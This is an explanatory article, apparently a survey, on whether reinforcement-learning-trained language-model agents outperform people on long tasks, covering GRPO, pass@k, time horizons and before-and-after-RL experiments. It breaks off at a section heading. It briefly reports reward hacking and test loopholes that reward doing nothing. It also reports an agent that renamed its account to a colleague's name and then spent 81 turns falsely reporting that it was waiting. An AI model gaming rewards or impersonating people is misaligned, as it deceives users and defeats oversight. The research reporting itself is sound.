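# Have language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning become superhuman at long tasks?

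## Agents, long tasks and what "superhuman" can mean

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running code or opening a web page, reads the result, and then chooses the next action, until it stops. People use agents to write software, analyse data, find security flaws and search for mathematical proofs. AI companies now train the underlying models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some agents have produced results on tasks of many hours that their developers or outside observers call superhuman, though both "superhuman" and "long" have several meanings.

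### One agent at work

A language model on its own can only turn text into more text, so it cannot open a file. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of OpenAI's coding agent Codex by following one small request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers.

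The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call (including a command line and a web search), a note on permissions, the name of the current folder, and the user's request. The model's first response is a call to run a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends all of it back to the model. In later rounds, the agent might list the source files, open a few to see how the parts connect, and write the diagram into the file. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user instead of a tool call, in this case to report that the diagram is there. Because the model's own output ends the loop, an agent can stop when the work is half done or wrong.

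Every round makes the prompt longer, and a model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may reach that limit. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the history with a shorter version, and continues from there.

The Cursor Research Team (2026), in *Composer 2 Technical Report*, puts the same process in symbols. Given a task prompt x, the agent takes actions a_1, …, a_T and receives responses y_1, …, y_T from its tools. The model, with weights θ, defines a probability distribution π_θ over possible next actions, and the agent draws each action from

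π_θ(a_i | x, a_1, y_1, …, a_{i−1}, y_{i−1}).

The result of the attempt is the final state of the files and programs the agent worked on. The scaffold affects nearly everything to the right of the bar, so a score measures the model and scaffold together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, reports a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold.

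### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trains coding agents. Each training task consists of a software project as it stood at one point in its history, a written description of a problem with it, a container holding the software the project needs, and a set of tests. The tests are usually of two kinds, which *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) defines for its own training set. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the original code and pass after the requested change. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after, and catch changes that break something else. The agent does not see the fail-to-pass tests.

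The trainer starts several attempts at the same task, each in its own sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run commands and edit files. When an attempt ends, the trainer extracts the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a clean copy of the project in a separate sandbox, and runs the tests there. The trainer converts the test results into a number, the reward. An algorithm then uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, and the adjusted model makes the later attempts. Before training, the Amazon team checks that each task's reference solution passes the tests and that an empty patch fails them. The team rejected two tasks because the empty patch passed, which would have rewarded an agent for doing nothing.

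A reward of this sort is a verifiable reward, meaning that an automatic check computes each score without human judgment. The rule can be simple. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a coding attempt earns 1.0 if all the tests pass on the final state and 0.0 otherwise. The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), where a checking function replaced the reward model, a second neural network that earlier methods had trained to predict which answers people would prefer. DeepSeek-AI (2025) avoided neural reward models for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because they are prone to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the task's author did not intend, without doing the work. Test suites also have loopholes, which a later section discusses.

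A raw reward is a poor guide to how the weights should change, because a pass on an easy task means less than a pass on a hard one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), deals with this by comparing each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. If a group of attempts earns rewards r_1, …, r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

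A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose that an agent tries to fix a bug four times and only the first patch passes, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the actions of the first attempt more probable and those of the other three less so. Had three of the four patches passed, each success would have earned only +0.58 and the lone failure −1.73.

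When a fraction p of a group of attempts succeeds under a pass-or-fail reward, each success has the advantage √((1−p)/p), so rarer successes get larger advantages. DeepSeek-AI drew 16 attempts per question; a single success among 16 would get about +3.87. If all attempts pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) points out that the training signal then vanishes. This happens on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the current model, so this kind of RL needs tasks that the model already solves some of the time.

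GRPO limits the size of each update in two ways. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to a band around 1, so the advantage stops contributing to the update once the output's probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction. It also adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

Developers alter the recipe. The Cursor team, for example, does not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so can magnify trivial differences in reward. If all four patches pass but a minor style penalty lowers one reward from 1.00 to 0.99, the standard deviation is only about 0.0043. The formula then gives three attempts +0.58 and the fourth −1.73, the same values as if the fourth had failed outright.

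Because training and testing both involve repeated attempts, a success rate needs a number attached to it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by making n attempts at a task, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n; they then average over tasks. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78. They also note what the larger figure assumes, namely an oracle who knows the tests and picks out the best of the k attempts. A user with five candidate patches and no tests has no such oracle. The difference between pass@1 and pass@k matters for judging RL as well, since training could make a model reliable at what it already managed occasionally,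 or could bring new tasks within its reach.

### Four things that people call "long"

The most common measure is human time, which is how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to complete the task. A model's time horizon is the human time of tasks at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page maintained by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Human time also depends on who the person is. METR times contractors who are new to the project, so its two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

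Length can also mean the number of steps. Chen, Wang and Qu define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or interactions it requires, but an agent may take many more steps than that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes and achieved nothing. The paper observes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a high step count is often a sign of error.

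The agent's own running time is a separate measure. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully, partly because they look fewer things up and write code in one go, where a person would work by trial and error. A task that takes a person two hours may therefore take an agent minutes. Conversely, an agent that ran all night may have spent most of that time waiting for a slow program or repeating the same steps.

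The final factor is the delay before feedback, which matters most in training. An attempt may involve hundreds of actions and earn a single reward at the end, and GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in the attempt. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that because an attempt can mix useful and useless actions, GRPO reinforces bad actions in successful attempts and penalizes good actions in failed ones. GRPO also compares every action with one average that stays fixed for the whole attempt, although the agent's expected reward may change sharply partway through, for instance when a search finds the right document. In the paper's experiments, GRPO became unstable as interactions lengthened. The older algorithm PPO, which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward at each point, stayed stable but learned more slowly. Feedback can be delayed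 even when a task takes only one action, as when an agent picks the settings for a simulation and waits a day for the result.

A task is long in the sense that matters here only if its parts depend on one another, however many hours they add up to. METR gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand people could finish the set in an hour because no problem depends on the answer to another, and a developer could send each problem to a fresh copy of a model. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task because each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

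Errors also add up differently in the two cases. Suppose an agent gets any one-hour piece of work right 90% of the time. It will solve about 900 of the thousand separate problems. But it will get through a project of ten one-hour stages, each building on the last, without a mistake only 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of the time. The rest of the time, whether it finishes depends on whether it notices and undoes its own errors, a skill the separate problems never test over more than an hour. From here on, a long-horizon task therefore means one coherent piece of work that would take a skilled person hours or more and that cannot be split into independent short pieces.

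### What "superhuman" could mean

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the question "Compared to which humans?" and distinguishes superhuman performance in a few narrow domains from superhuman general intelligence. The Go-playing program AlphaGo was superhuman in the narrow sense. All the senses of "superhuman" below are also narrow, because they describe performance on particular tasks. A system may meet one of them on one task and none on another.

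In the weakest meaningful sense, an agent is superhuman if it does better than hired professionals in the same time. Testing this requires a matched budget, meaning that people and agents get the same task and the same time or money. They also need the same instructions, tools and scoring procedure, and the people should come from the right profession and be paid decently. Even with equal time, the test's designers must decide how to treat multiple attempts, because a fast agent can make many in an hour. If the hidden tests are used to select the agent's best attempt, people should get the same help.

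Human baselines, the human results that researchers compare a model with, have often fallen well short of this. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the baselines for popular tests of language understanding. For one test, people had answered 100 questions, about 3% of the set used to test the systems. For another, the crowdworkers earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Beating such a baseline shows rather little about what a motivated expert could do.

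A far stronger claim is that the agent beats the best people at any time budget. *Superhuman* is the top level of the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 and that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces. On that scale, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everybody. Declerck and colleagues cite the chess match between IBM's Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov as a case where the human opponent was the best available. But chess matches have time limits, and people and agents may improve at different rates when given more time. An agent that leads after two hours, while the person is still reading the code, could trail after twenty. Supporting this claim therefore requires comparing the agent with leading experts at longer and longer time budgets, until more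 time stops helping the experts.

An agent might instead produce a result that no person has obtained, such as a proof of an open conjecture. This compares the agent with everyone who has tried the problem, so no human has to be tested. Reviewers do have to verify the result, search the literature for earlier versions, and find out how hard people had tried, since a problem may stay open for fifty years because it is difficult or because few people worked on it. One success is enough, even after a thousand failed attempts, so the result shows that the system can make such a discovery but doesn't show how often it would. Reviewers also have to ask how much the people who chose the problem and steered the work contributed.

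In its weakest sense, "superhuman" means faster or cheaper at equal quality, as pocket calculators have long been. The comparison requires evidence that the quality is equal, and it must count all the time and money spent on both sides, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking. Suppose that an agent needs 15 minutes for a job that takes a person two hours, succeeds half the time, and leaves work that takes 30 minutes to check. If the person does the job afresh after each failure, the average time is 15 + 30 + 60 = 105 minutes. That is only an eighth less than the person would need alone, although the agent works eight times as fast. METR's remark about speed applies only to tasks that agents complete successfully, so it is not enough for this kind of comparison.

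### Two claims

The statement that RL has made agents superhuman at long tasks combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that agents outperform people on long tasks, in one of the senses above. This claim is about the finished system, so how the developer trained it is irrelevant. The evidence has to include a comparison with people, or at least with a record of what people have done.

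The other claim is that RL caused the performance. This can be tested without human participants, by comparing the same model before and after RL with the same scaffold, tools and token allowance. Comparing a new product with an old one doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because too much else has changed. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 by training an existing model, Kimi K2.5, on a large body of code, fine-tuning it briefly on example tasks, and then applying RL. Its scaffold also affects the results. Either claim could be true without the other. RL may greatly improve an agent that still performs worse than a competent professional, and an agent may outperform professionals mainly because of what its model learned before RL.

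## Training experiments: what reinforcement learning adds

A gain from RL that looks small on a single step can make a large difference over hundreds of steps, so the calculation of how per-step gains compound comes before the training experiments.

### From step accuracy to task length

The earlier calculation for a project of ten stages extends to any number of steps. If an agent gets each of t steps right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and a single mistake ruins the whole task, it succeeds with probability p^t. Setting p^t equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length H at which the agent succeeds at that rate:

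H = ln s / ln p.

At a success rate of 50% (s = 0.5), an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete tasks of about 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can complete tasks of about 693. The second agent would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, although it can do tasks ten times as long. For a user who wants success 80% of the time, the limits fall to about 22 steps for the first agent and 223 for the second.

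When p, the chance of getting each step right, is close to 1, ln p is roughly −(1 − p), so the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Halving the error rate doubles that length. An agent whose accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75% improves by less each time, but the length grows from 69 to 138 to 277 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain how progress could appear to be slowing on tests of short tasks while the length of tasks that METR measures keeps doubling.

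The formula assumes that step accuracy stays constant through the task and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues call both assumptions simplifications, and they ran an experiment to test how far real models depart from the first.

### When errors are not independent

Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to many five-letter words. In every turn the experimenters supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the knowledge the task required, so any failure had to come from carrying out the plan.

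Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the test got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the share of mistake-free runs would not have dropped below half until turn 69. A drop to half by turn 15 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, and accuracy did fall as the runs went on.

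Accuracy could fall because the prompt gets longer or because it contains mistakes. To tell these apart, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. When the record included wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 was lower, and it fell further with each increase in their share. Larger models were just as vulnerable. The paper calls this effect self-conditioning, and explains that a model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way will continue text full of errors with more errors.

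Self-conditioning, in which a model imitates its own earlier mistakes, doesn't affect an agent's chance of completing a task that a single mistake would ruin, because before that mistake there are none to imitate. It hurts performance on tasks where the agent could still repair an error, which include most software work, because one mistake makes another more likely while the agent is trying to recover.

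The accuracy of Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering, held steady at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their developer had used RL to train this mode, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may shift a model from continuing its context towards succeeding at the task. Another explanation they give is that the thinking models discard their earlier reasoning and start each turn more or less afresh. When the experimenters deleted earlier turns for the non-thinking models, those models also improved, without further training.

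A second test measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could do no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made from the same pretrained model largely by RL, did more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176. The reasoning models also generated far more text before answering, so the improvement from V3 to R1 reflects both RL and extra computation during the test. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, since a real task offers many possible actions and often more than one good plan. They note that people usually get better at a task with practice, but they compare the models only with one another.

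### Three models before and after RL

Three teams trained agents on realistic tasks and reported scores from before and after the RL stage. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a model to find faults, repair programs and configure systems in a Linux terminal. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained one to reproduce machine-learning papers. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained small models to operate everyday applications and repair software, using a recipe they call CANOPY. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, except on PaperBench and Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which give partial credit.

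| System and starting model | Test | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, from Qwen3.5-122B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 49.4 | 64.0 | 14.6 |
| T1 | Terminal-Bench Hard (100-task set) | 28.3 | 38.0 | 9.7 |
| T1 | Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (46 tasks) | 23.6 | 27.9 | 4.3 |
| KLong, from GLM-4.5-Air-Base | PaperBench Code-Dev (20 papers) | 55.9 | 62.6 | 6.7 |
| KLong | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 60.8 | 62.8 | 2.0 |
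| KLong | Terminal-Bench Hard (48-task set) | 14.6 | 16.7 | 2.1 |
| KLong | SEC-bench (300 tasks) | 5.0 | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| CANOPY, from Qwen3-14B | AppWorld, normal test (168 tasks) | 32.4 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| CANOPY | AppWorld, challenge test (417 tasks) | 19.7 | 66.1 | 46.4 |
| CANOPY, from Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 31.3 | 47.9 | 16.6 |

RL raised every score in the table, by 2 to 51 points. How each team obtained its figures affects how much of the gain to credit to RL.

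T1 was first trained by supervised learning to imitate selected attempts at synthetic terminal tasks, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 43.8% to 49.4% (44 of 89 tasks). RL on 15,000 further tasks then raised it to 64.0% (57 tasks). No training tasks came from the three test sets, and all the checkpoints ran in the same scaffold. From these scores, Yang and colleagues attribute nearly three-quarters of the total improvement to RL.

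That share is probably too high. The team scored the model on Terminal-Bench every ten training steps and reported the best result, from step 110. Between steps 20 and 60 the score had stayed between 55.1% and 57.3%, so a run that ended there would have shown a gain of only six to eight points from RL. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the result when the same test is used for both selection and reporting. The late rise may still be real, because the score had already reached 61.8% at step 70, but a fresh test would be better evidence.

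The 14.6 points are what RL added after supervised training, and the gain might not be the same without that earlier stage. In an earlier run, Yang and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, using a pass-or-fail reward and a different set of tasks, and the score peaked at 47.2%, below what the supervised stage alone had achieved. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two runs differed in too many ways to isolate any one cause. The choice of algorithm also made a difference. With the same tasks and reward as the PPO run, GRPO scored 51.7% at both step 10 and step 20, whereas PPO had reached 56.2% by step 10.

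In KLong, by contrast, imitation raised the score more than RL did. Liu and colleagues first gave their base model general supervised training, after which it scored 38.6 on PaperBench Code-Dev. In this version of the benchmark, a judge model grades the agent's code against a detailed rubric without running it. They then trained the model to imitate thousands of long transcripts from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, splitting each transcript into overlapping pieces that would fit in the context window. This raised the score by 17.3 points. It also increased the agent's average number of turns from 115 to 733 and its running time from 1.5 hours to 8.9. RL then added 6.7 points, which still left the model below Claude's score of 69.8.

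CANOPY measures the effect of RL most cleanly because it has no supervised stage on the target tasks. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated world of nine applications and about 100 users in which the agent writes and runs Python code. At each of 90 training steps, the model attempted every task 32 times, for about 259,000 attempts in all. The table compares the model before and after training, with the same limit of 100 turns. The challenge test includes applications that never appeared in training, so the 46-point gain there cannot come from memorizing the 90 tasks.

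For the software-repair version, Pu and colleagues removed every code repository in SWE-bench Verified from the training set and again compared the models at a matched allowance. The gain was smaller, at 16.6 points. One plausible reason is that AppWorld is a narrow domain with a fixed set of 457 functions, so a model can learn most of what it needs from practice, while SWE-bench draws on varied real projects.

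None of the three teams tested people on the same tasks. The closest comparison comes from Liu and colleagues' results on MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning competitions that rates an agent's entry by where it would have placed among the human entrants. The agent matched or beat the median human entry in 5 of 22 competitions before RL and in 6 after it. PaperBench has its own human trial, described in a later section, but KLong's scores are not compared with it. T1's final score of 64% on Terminal-Bench can therefore be compared with other models' scores, but we don't know whether a system administrator would have solved 40% of the tasks or all of them.

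### How far the gains reach towards longer tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives agents about an hour per task. On Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which was designed to require much more sustained work, T1's supervised stage added 4.7 points and RL added 4.3. RL accounted for just under half of the improvement there, compared with nearly three-quarters on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Within Terminal-Bench 2.1, RL raised the success rate from 58% to 78% on medium-difficulty tasks, but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones.

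The models also rank differently on the two tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored far below T1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (51.5% in the T1 team's scaffold) but far above it on the long-horizon test (37.3). Performance on hour-long terminal tasks is evidently a poor guide to performance on longer ones, at least for a model trained intensively on the shorter kind.

In KLong, Liu and colleagues tried to train directly on long attempts. A full attempt at reproducing a paper can take 12 hours, which makes ordinary RL impractical, so they cut attempts off after 2 hours in the first stage, 4 in the second and 6 in the third. The scores after the three stages were 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6. The team concludes that longer time limits improve performance, but the stages ran in sequence, so the six-hour model had also received the most training. Separating the effect of the time limit from that of extra training would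 require a control given the same total training at a two-hour limit.

Scores on individual papers also changed a lot in ways the average doesn't show. On one paper, the score fell from 42.6 before RL to 1.3 after the first stage, then went to 35.8 and 35.6. The final model beat the supervised one on 14 of the 20 papers. The gains on other benchmarks amount to 10 more tasks out of 500 in software repair, 1 more out of 48 in the terminal, and 8 more out of 300 in computer security. All three gains are small, and the extra terminal task could easily be luck.

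RL also increased the number of turns the agent took. In one evaluation, T1 averaged 94 turns per task, compared with 31 before RL, although both models had the same allowance. Long tasks require persistence, but persistence can also use up time without solving the task. On six unsolved tasks that Yang and colleagues examined, T1 spent between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time, while GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 6 to 40. They conclude that more turns help only when the agent can also diagnose faults, recover from them and decide when to stop.

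### Rewarding only the finished task

A long task often has a clear test at the end and nothing before it. Whether RL can learn from that alone affects how far developers can extend it. As the previous section described, GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains at least one success and one failure is

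1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

For a hard task that the model solves in 5% of attempts, a group of 8 attempts is informative 34% of the time, and a group of 32 is informative 81% of the time. Pu and colleagues argue that earlier teams, which used groups of 8 or fewer, wrongly concluded that the hardest tasks were useless or even harmful for training. In CANOPY, an attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The team retrained the model with one component changed at a time. Cutting the group from 32 to 8 lowered the AppWorld score by 16.4 points, leaving out the hardest tasks lowered it by 6.0, and replacing the pass-or-fail reward with credit for each test passed lowered it by 1.8. The team ran each variant only once, and the run with smaller groups also had a quarter as many attempts to learn from, so that run does not show that coverage alone caused the 16.4-point drop.

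Other experiments support giving partial credit. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Trained using GRPO with a reward only at the end, the model solved 76.7% of the short tasks but 53.5% of the long ones, whose shortest solution takes more than seven actions. Between 39% and 47% of the training attempts reached at least one intermediate goal, such as picking up the right object, but then failed. The model learned nothing from reaching those goals. When the team rewarded progress towards each goal, success on the long tasks rose to 92.9%.

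Yang and colleagues had a similar experience with a far larger model. Most of their tasks were too hard for it to complete, so a pass-or-fail reward gave almost every attempt a zero. They switched to a reward equal to the number of tests passed divided by 20, regardless of how many tests the task had. An agent that passed 10 of 20 tests got 0.5, while one that passed 2 of 4 got only 0.1. They reasoned that harder tasks have more tests and that passing ten tests takes more work than passing two.

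These results are consistent with one another if the outcome depends mainly on p, the model's success rate at the start of training. To get an informative group 80% of the time, a developer needs about 32 attempts when p is 5%, about 320 when p is 0.5%, and about 1,600 when p is 0.1%. A task with ten times as many steps has a far lower p, and each attempt takes longer. A reward given only at the end can be enough for tasks of dozens of steps that a model already completes occasionally. For work that takes a person days, developers will probably need partial credit, a supervised start, or a sequence of gradually longer tasks, and each of these makes it harder to attribute the result to RL alone.

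### New ability or greater reliability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more of the problems. Yue and colleagues interpret this to mean that RL makes a model favour good solutions it could already produce, and lose some others, rather than teaching it to solve new problems.

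A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time. After RL, it solves eight of them 90% of the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 72%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve all ten, while the trained model can solve only eight.

Researchers at Nvidia replied later that year with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and trained on too few kinds of problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL for more than 2,000 steps on problems that included mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and took measures to keep its outputs varied. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest on problems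 where the original had been weakest, and small where it was already strong.

Both of those studies test models on problems they answer in one go, while Pu and colleagues test agents. Their trained model completed 86.9% of AppWorld's normal test tasks in a single run, whereas the base model completed 58.9% in at least one of four runs. They conclude that RL added ability that repeated sampling cannot reach. But Yue and colleagues' argument is about dozens or hundreds of attempts, and four are too few to test it. The AppWorld comparison shows that a user with four tries would do much better with the trained model, but not that the base model would still be behind after 200 tries.

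Groups in which all 32 attempts failed were common early in training but disappeared within about ten steps. This suggests that practice on other tasks carried over, since the model had no successes to learn from in those groups. However, some of these tasks may already have been within the base model's reach, because a task with a 5% success rate produces 32 straight failures about one time in five.

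On long tasks, the distinction between giving an agent new abilities and making it more reliable matters less. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes a 693-step task about once in 1,060 tries. If RL raises its step accuracy to 99.9%, it succeeds half the time. Someone measuring pass@1000 would find that the base agent has a 61% chance of solving the task at least once in 1,000 tries, and might conclude that RL had created nothing new. On a task of 6,930 steps, the base agent's chance per attempt is below one in 10^30, and the trained agent's is about one in a thousand. The base agent can in principle produce the right sequence of actions, but no one could run it often enough to see it.

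Repeated sampling also becomes less practical as tasks get longer, because someone has to run and check a thousand attempts at a day's work. An agent that usually succeeds on the first attempt is therefore more useful than a base model with the same pass@1000.

An agent can become more reliable by correcting its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. If it errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and in the simple model it again reaches 693 steps. RL on whole tasks gives an agent practice at this because its attempts contain its own mistakes, while an expert's transcripts mostly show work that is going well. Wang and colleagues found a large difference between the two kinds of training on ALFWorld, where their RL method solved 91.4% of tasks and supervised training on ideal solutions solved 43%. Recovering from errors lets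 an agent complete longer tasks, whether it is a new ability or a more reliable old one.

### From small experiments to frontier models

The experiments above differ greatly from the training of a leading commercial model. T1, the largest, ran for about 110 training steps of an hour each, and Yang and colleagues switched off the model's ability to reason at length before acting. Many other studies are much smaller. In *Environments as Scaffold*, for instance, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on simulated science experiments and tool use. In their pilot study, each attempt ended after 15 interactions. RL with GRPO raised the smaller model's score on the science tasks from 3.9% to 28.9%. Like the T1 team, they reported the highest score from a series of evaluations.

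Small experiments consistently show that RL improves agents, but they are much less informative about how large the effect is for frontier models. A stronger starting model may have less to gain. On SWE-bench Verified, KLong gained 2 points from a start of 60.8%, while the CANOPY model that started at 31.3% gained 16.6. A frontier developer can also use more tasks, longer attempts and many more updates, which could make the effect larger. An open model trained for one kind of work in one scaffold may gain more in that setting than a general model would.

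AI companies have disclosed a little about how much computation they use for RL. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run RL at the scale of pretraining, the first and traditionally far larger stage, in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training of its V3.2 model, which includes RL, had used more than a tenth as much computation as pretraining. These figures show that RL had become a major use of computation, but they don't show what the same computation would have achieved if used for something else.

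The main argument that RL drove frontier progress rests on timing. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organization Epoch AI, reports that the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two years before. It dates the acceleration to April 2024 and finds a similar one in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Epoch AI observes that both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on RL. The timing matches only loosely, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the index sped up.

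A more detailed analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later data. On three of the measures, two straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. All three measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and RL is easiest to apply. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

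RL could explain this pattern, but so could the newer systems' extra computation and tools, since WeirdML withholds the tools and limits the attempts. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of RL, more computation at the time of use, and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so it cannot separate their effects. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the change, too little to rule out an acceleration on that benchmark.

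*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025) reports that progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps despite large increases in RL. Its author had thought it plausible that greatly scaled-up RL would bring agents to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that point in 2025. The assessment covers only one year, and later models have moved well past the ones it discussed, but it does count against the simplest version of the argument that RL is the main driver, in which capability closely follows RL spending.

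The small experiments also show that factors other than RL can produce large gains. GPT-5.4 solved 54.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the T1 team's scaffold and 77.3% in OpenAI's own scaffold on a public leaderboard. This 22.5-point difference is larger than T1's gain from RL, although other settings may have differed as well. Imitating a stronger model raised KLong's score by 17.3 points. On AppWorld, a larger allowance of turns and tokens raised Qwen3-14B without RL training from 22.8% to 32.4%, but RL clearly did more, because the trained model reached 79.5% even with the smaller allowance.

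Better pretraining is harder to rule out as a cause of agents' gains. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining progress (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer responded by plotting his own company's pretraining loss over time (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Because it is measured before RL begins, it depends only on pretraining. The loss has fallen at both companies. Their RL has therefore started from better and better models, and some of each new agent's improvement over its predecessor would have appeared with no change in RL.

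These loss records do not show how much each stage of training contributed to the finished agents. Kaplan writes that loss can predict a model's strength after pretraining, and that the RL stage then teaches the model, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. To isolate the effect of RL, a company would have to repeat the T1 comparison on a frontier model. It would train one copy of a pretrained model with RL, give another copy an equal amount of further supervised training, and test both on long tasks under the same conditions.

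## Task suites measured in human working time

METR has tested models dating back to 2019 on long tasks, and it reports each result as a time horizon. These results are the best-known evidence that agents can now complete much longer tasks than they used to. They cannot isolate the effect of RL, because outsiders cannot retrain a frontier model with and without it. They also compare models with people less directly than a figure such as "12 hours" suggests.

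### The tasks and the people who did them

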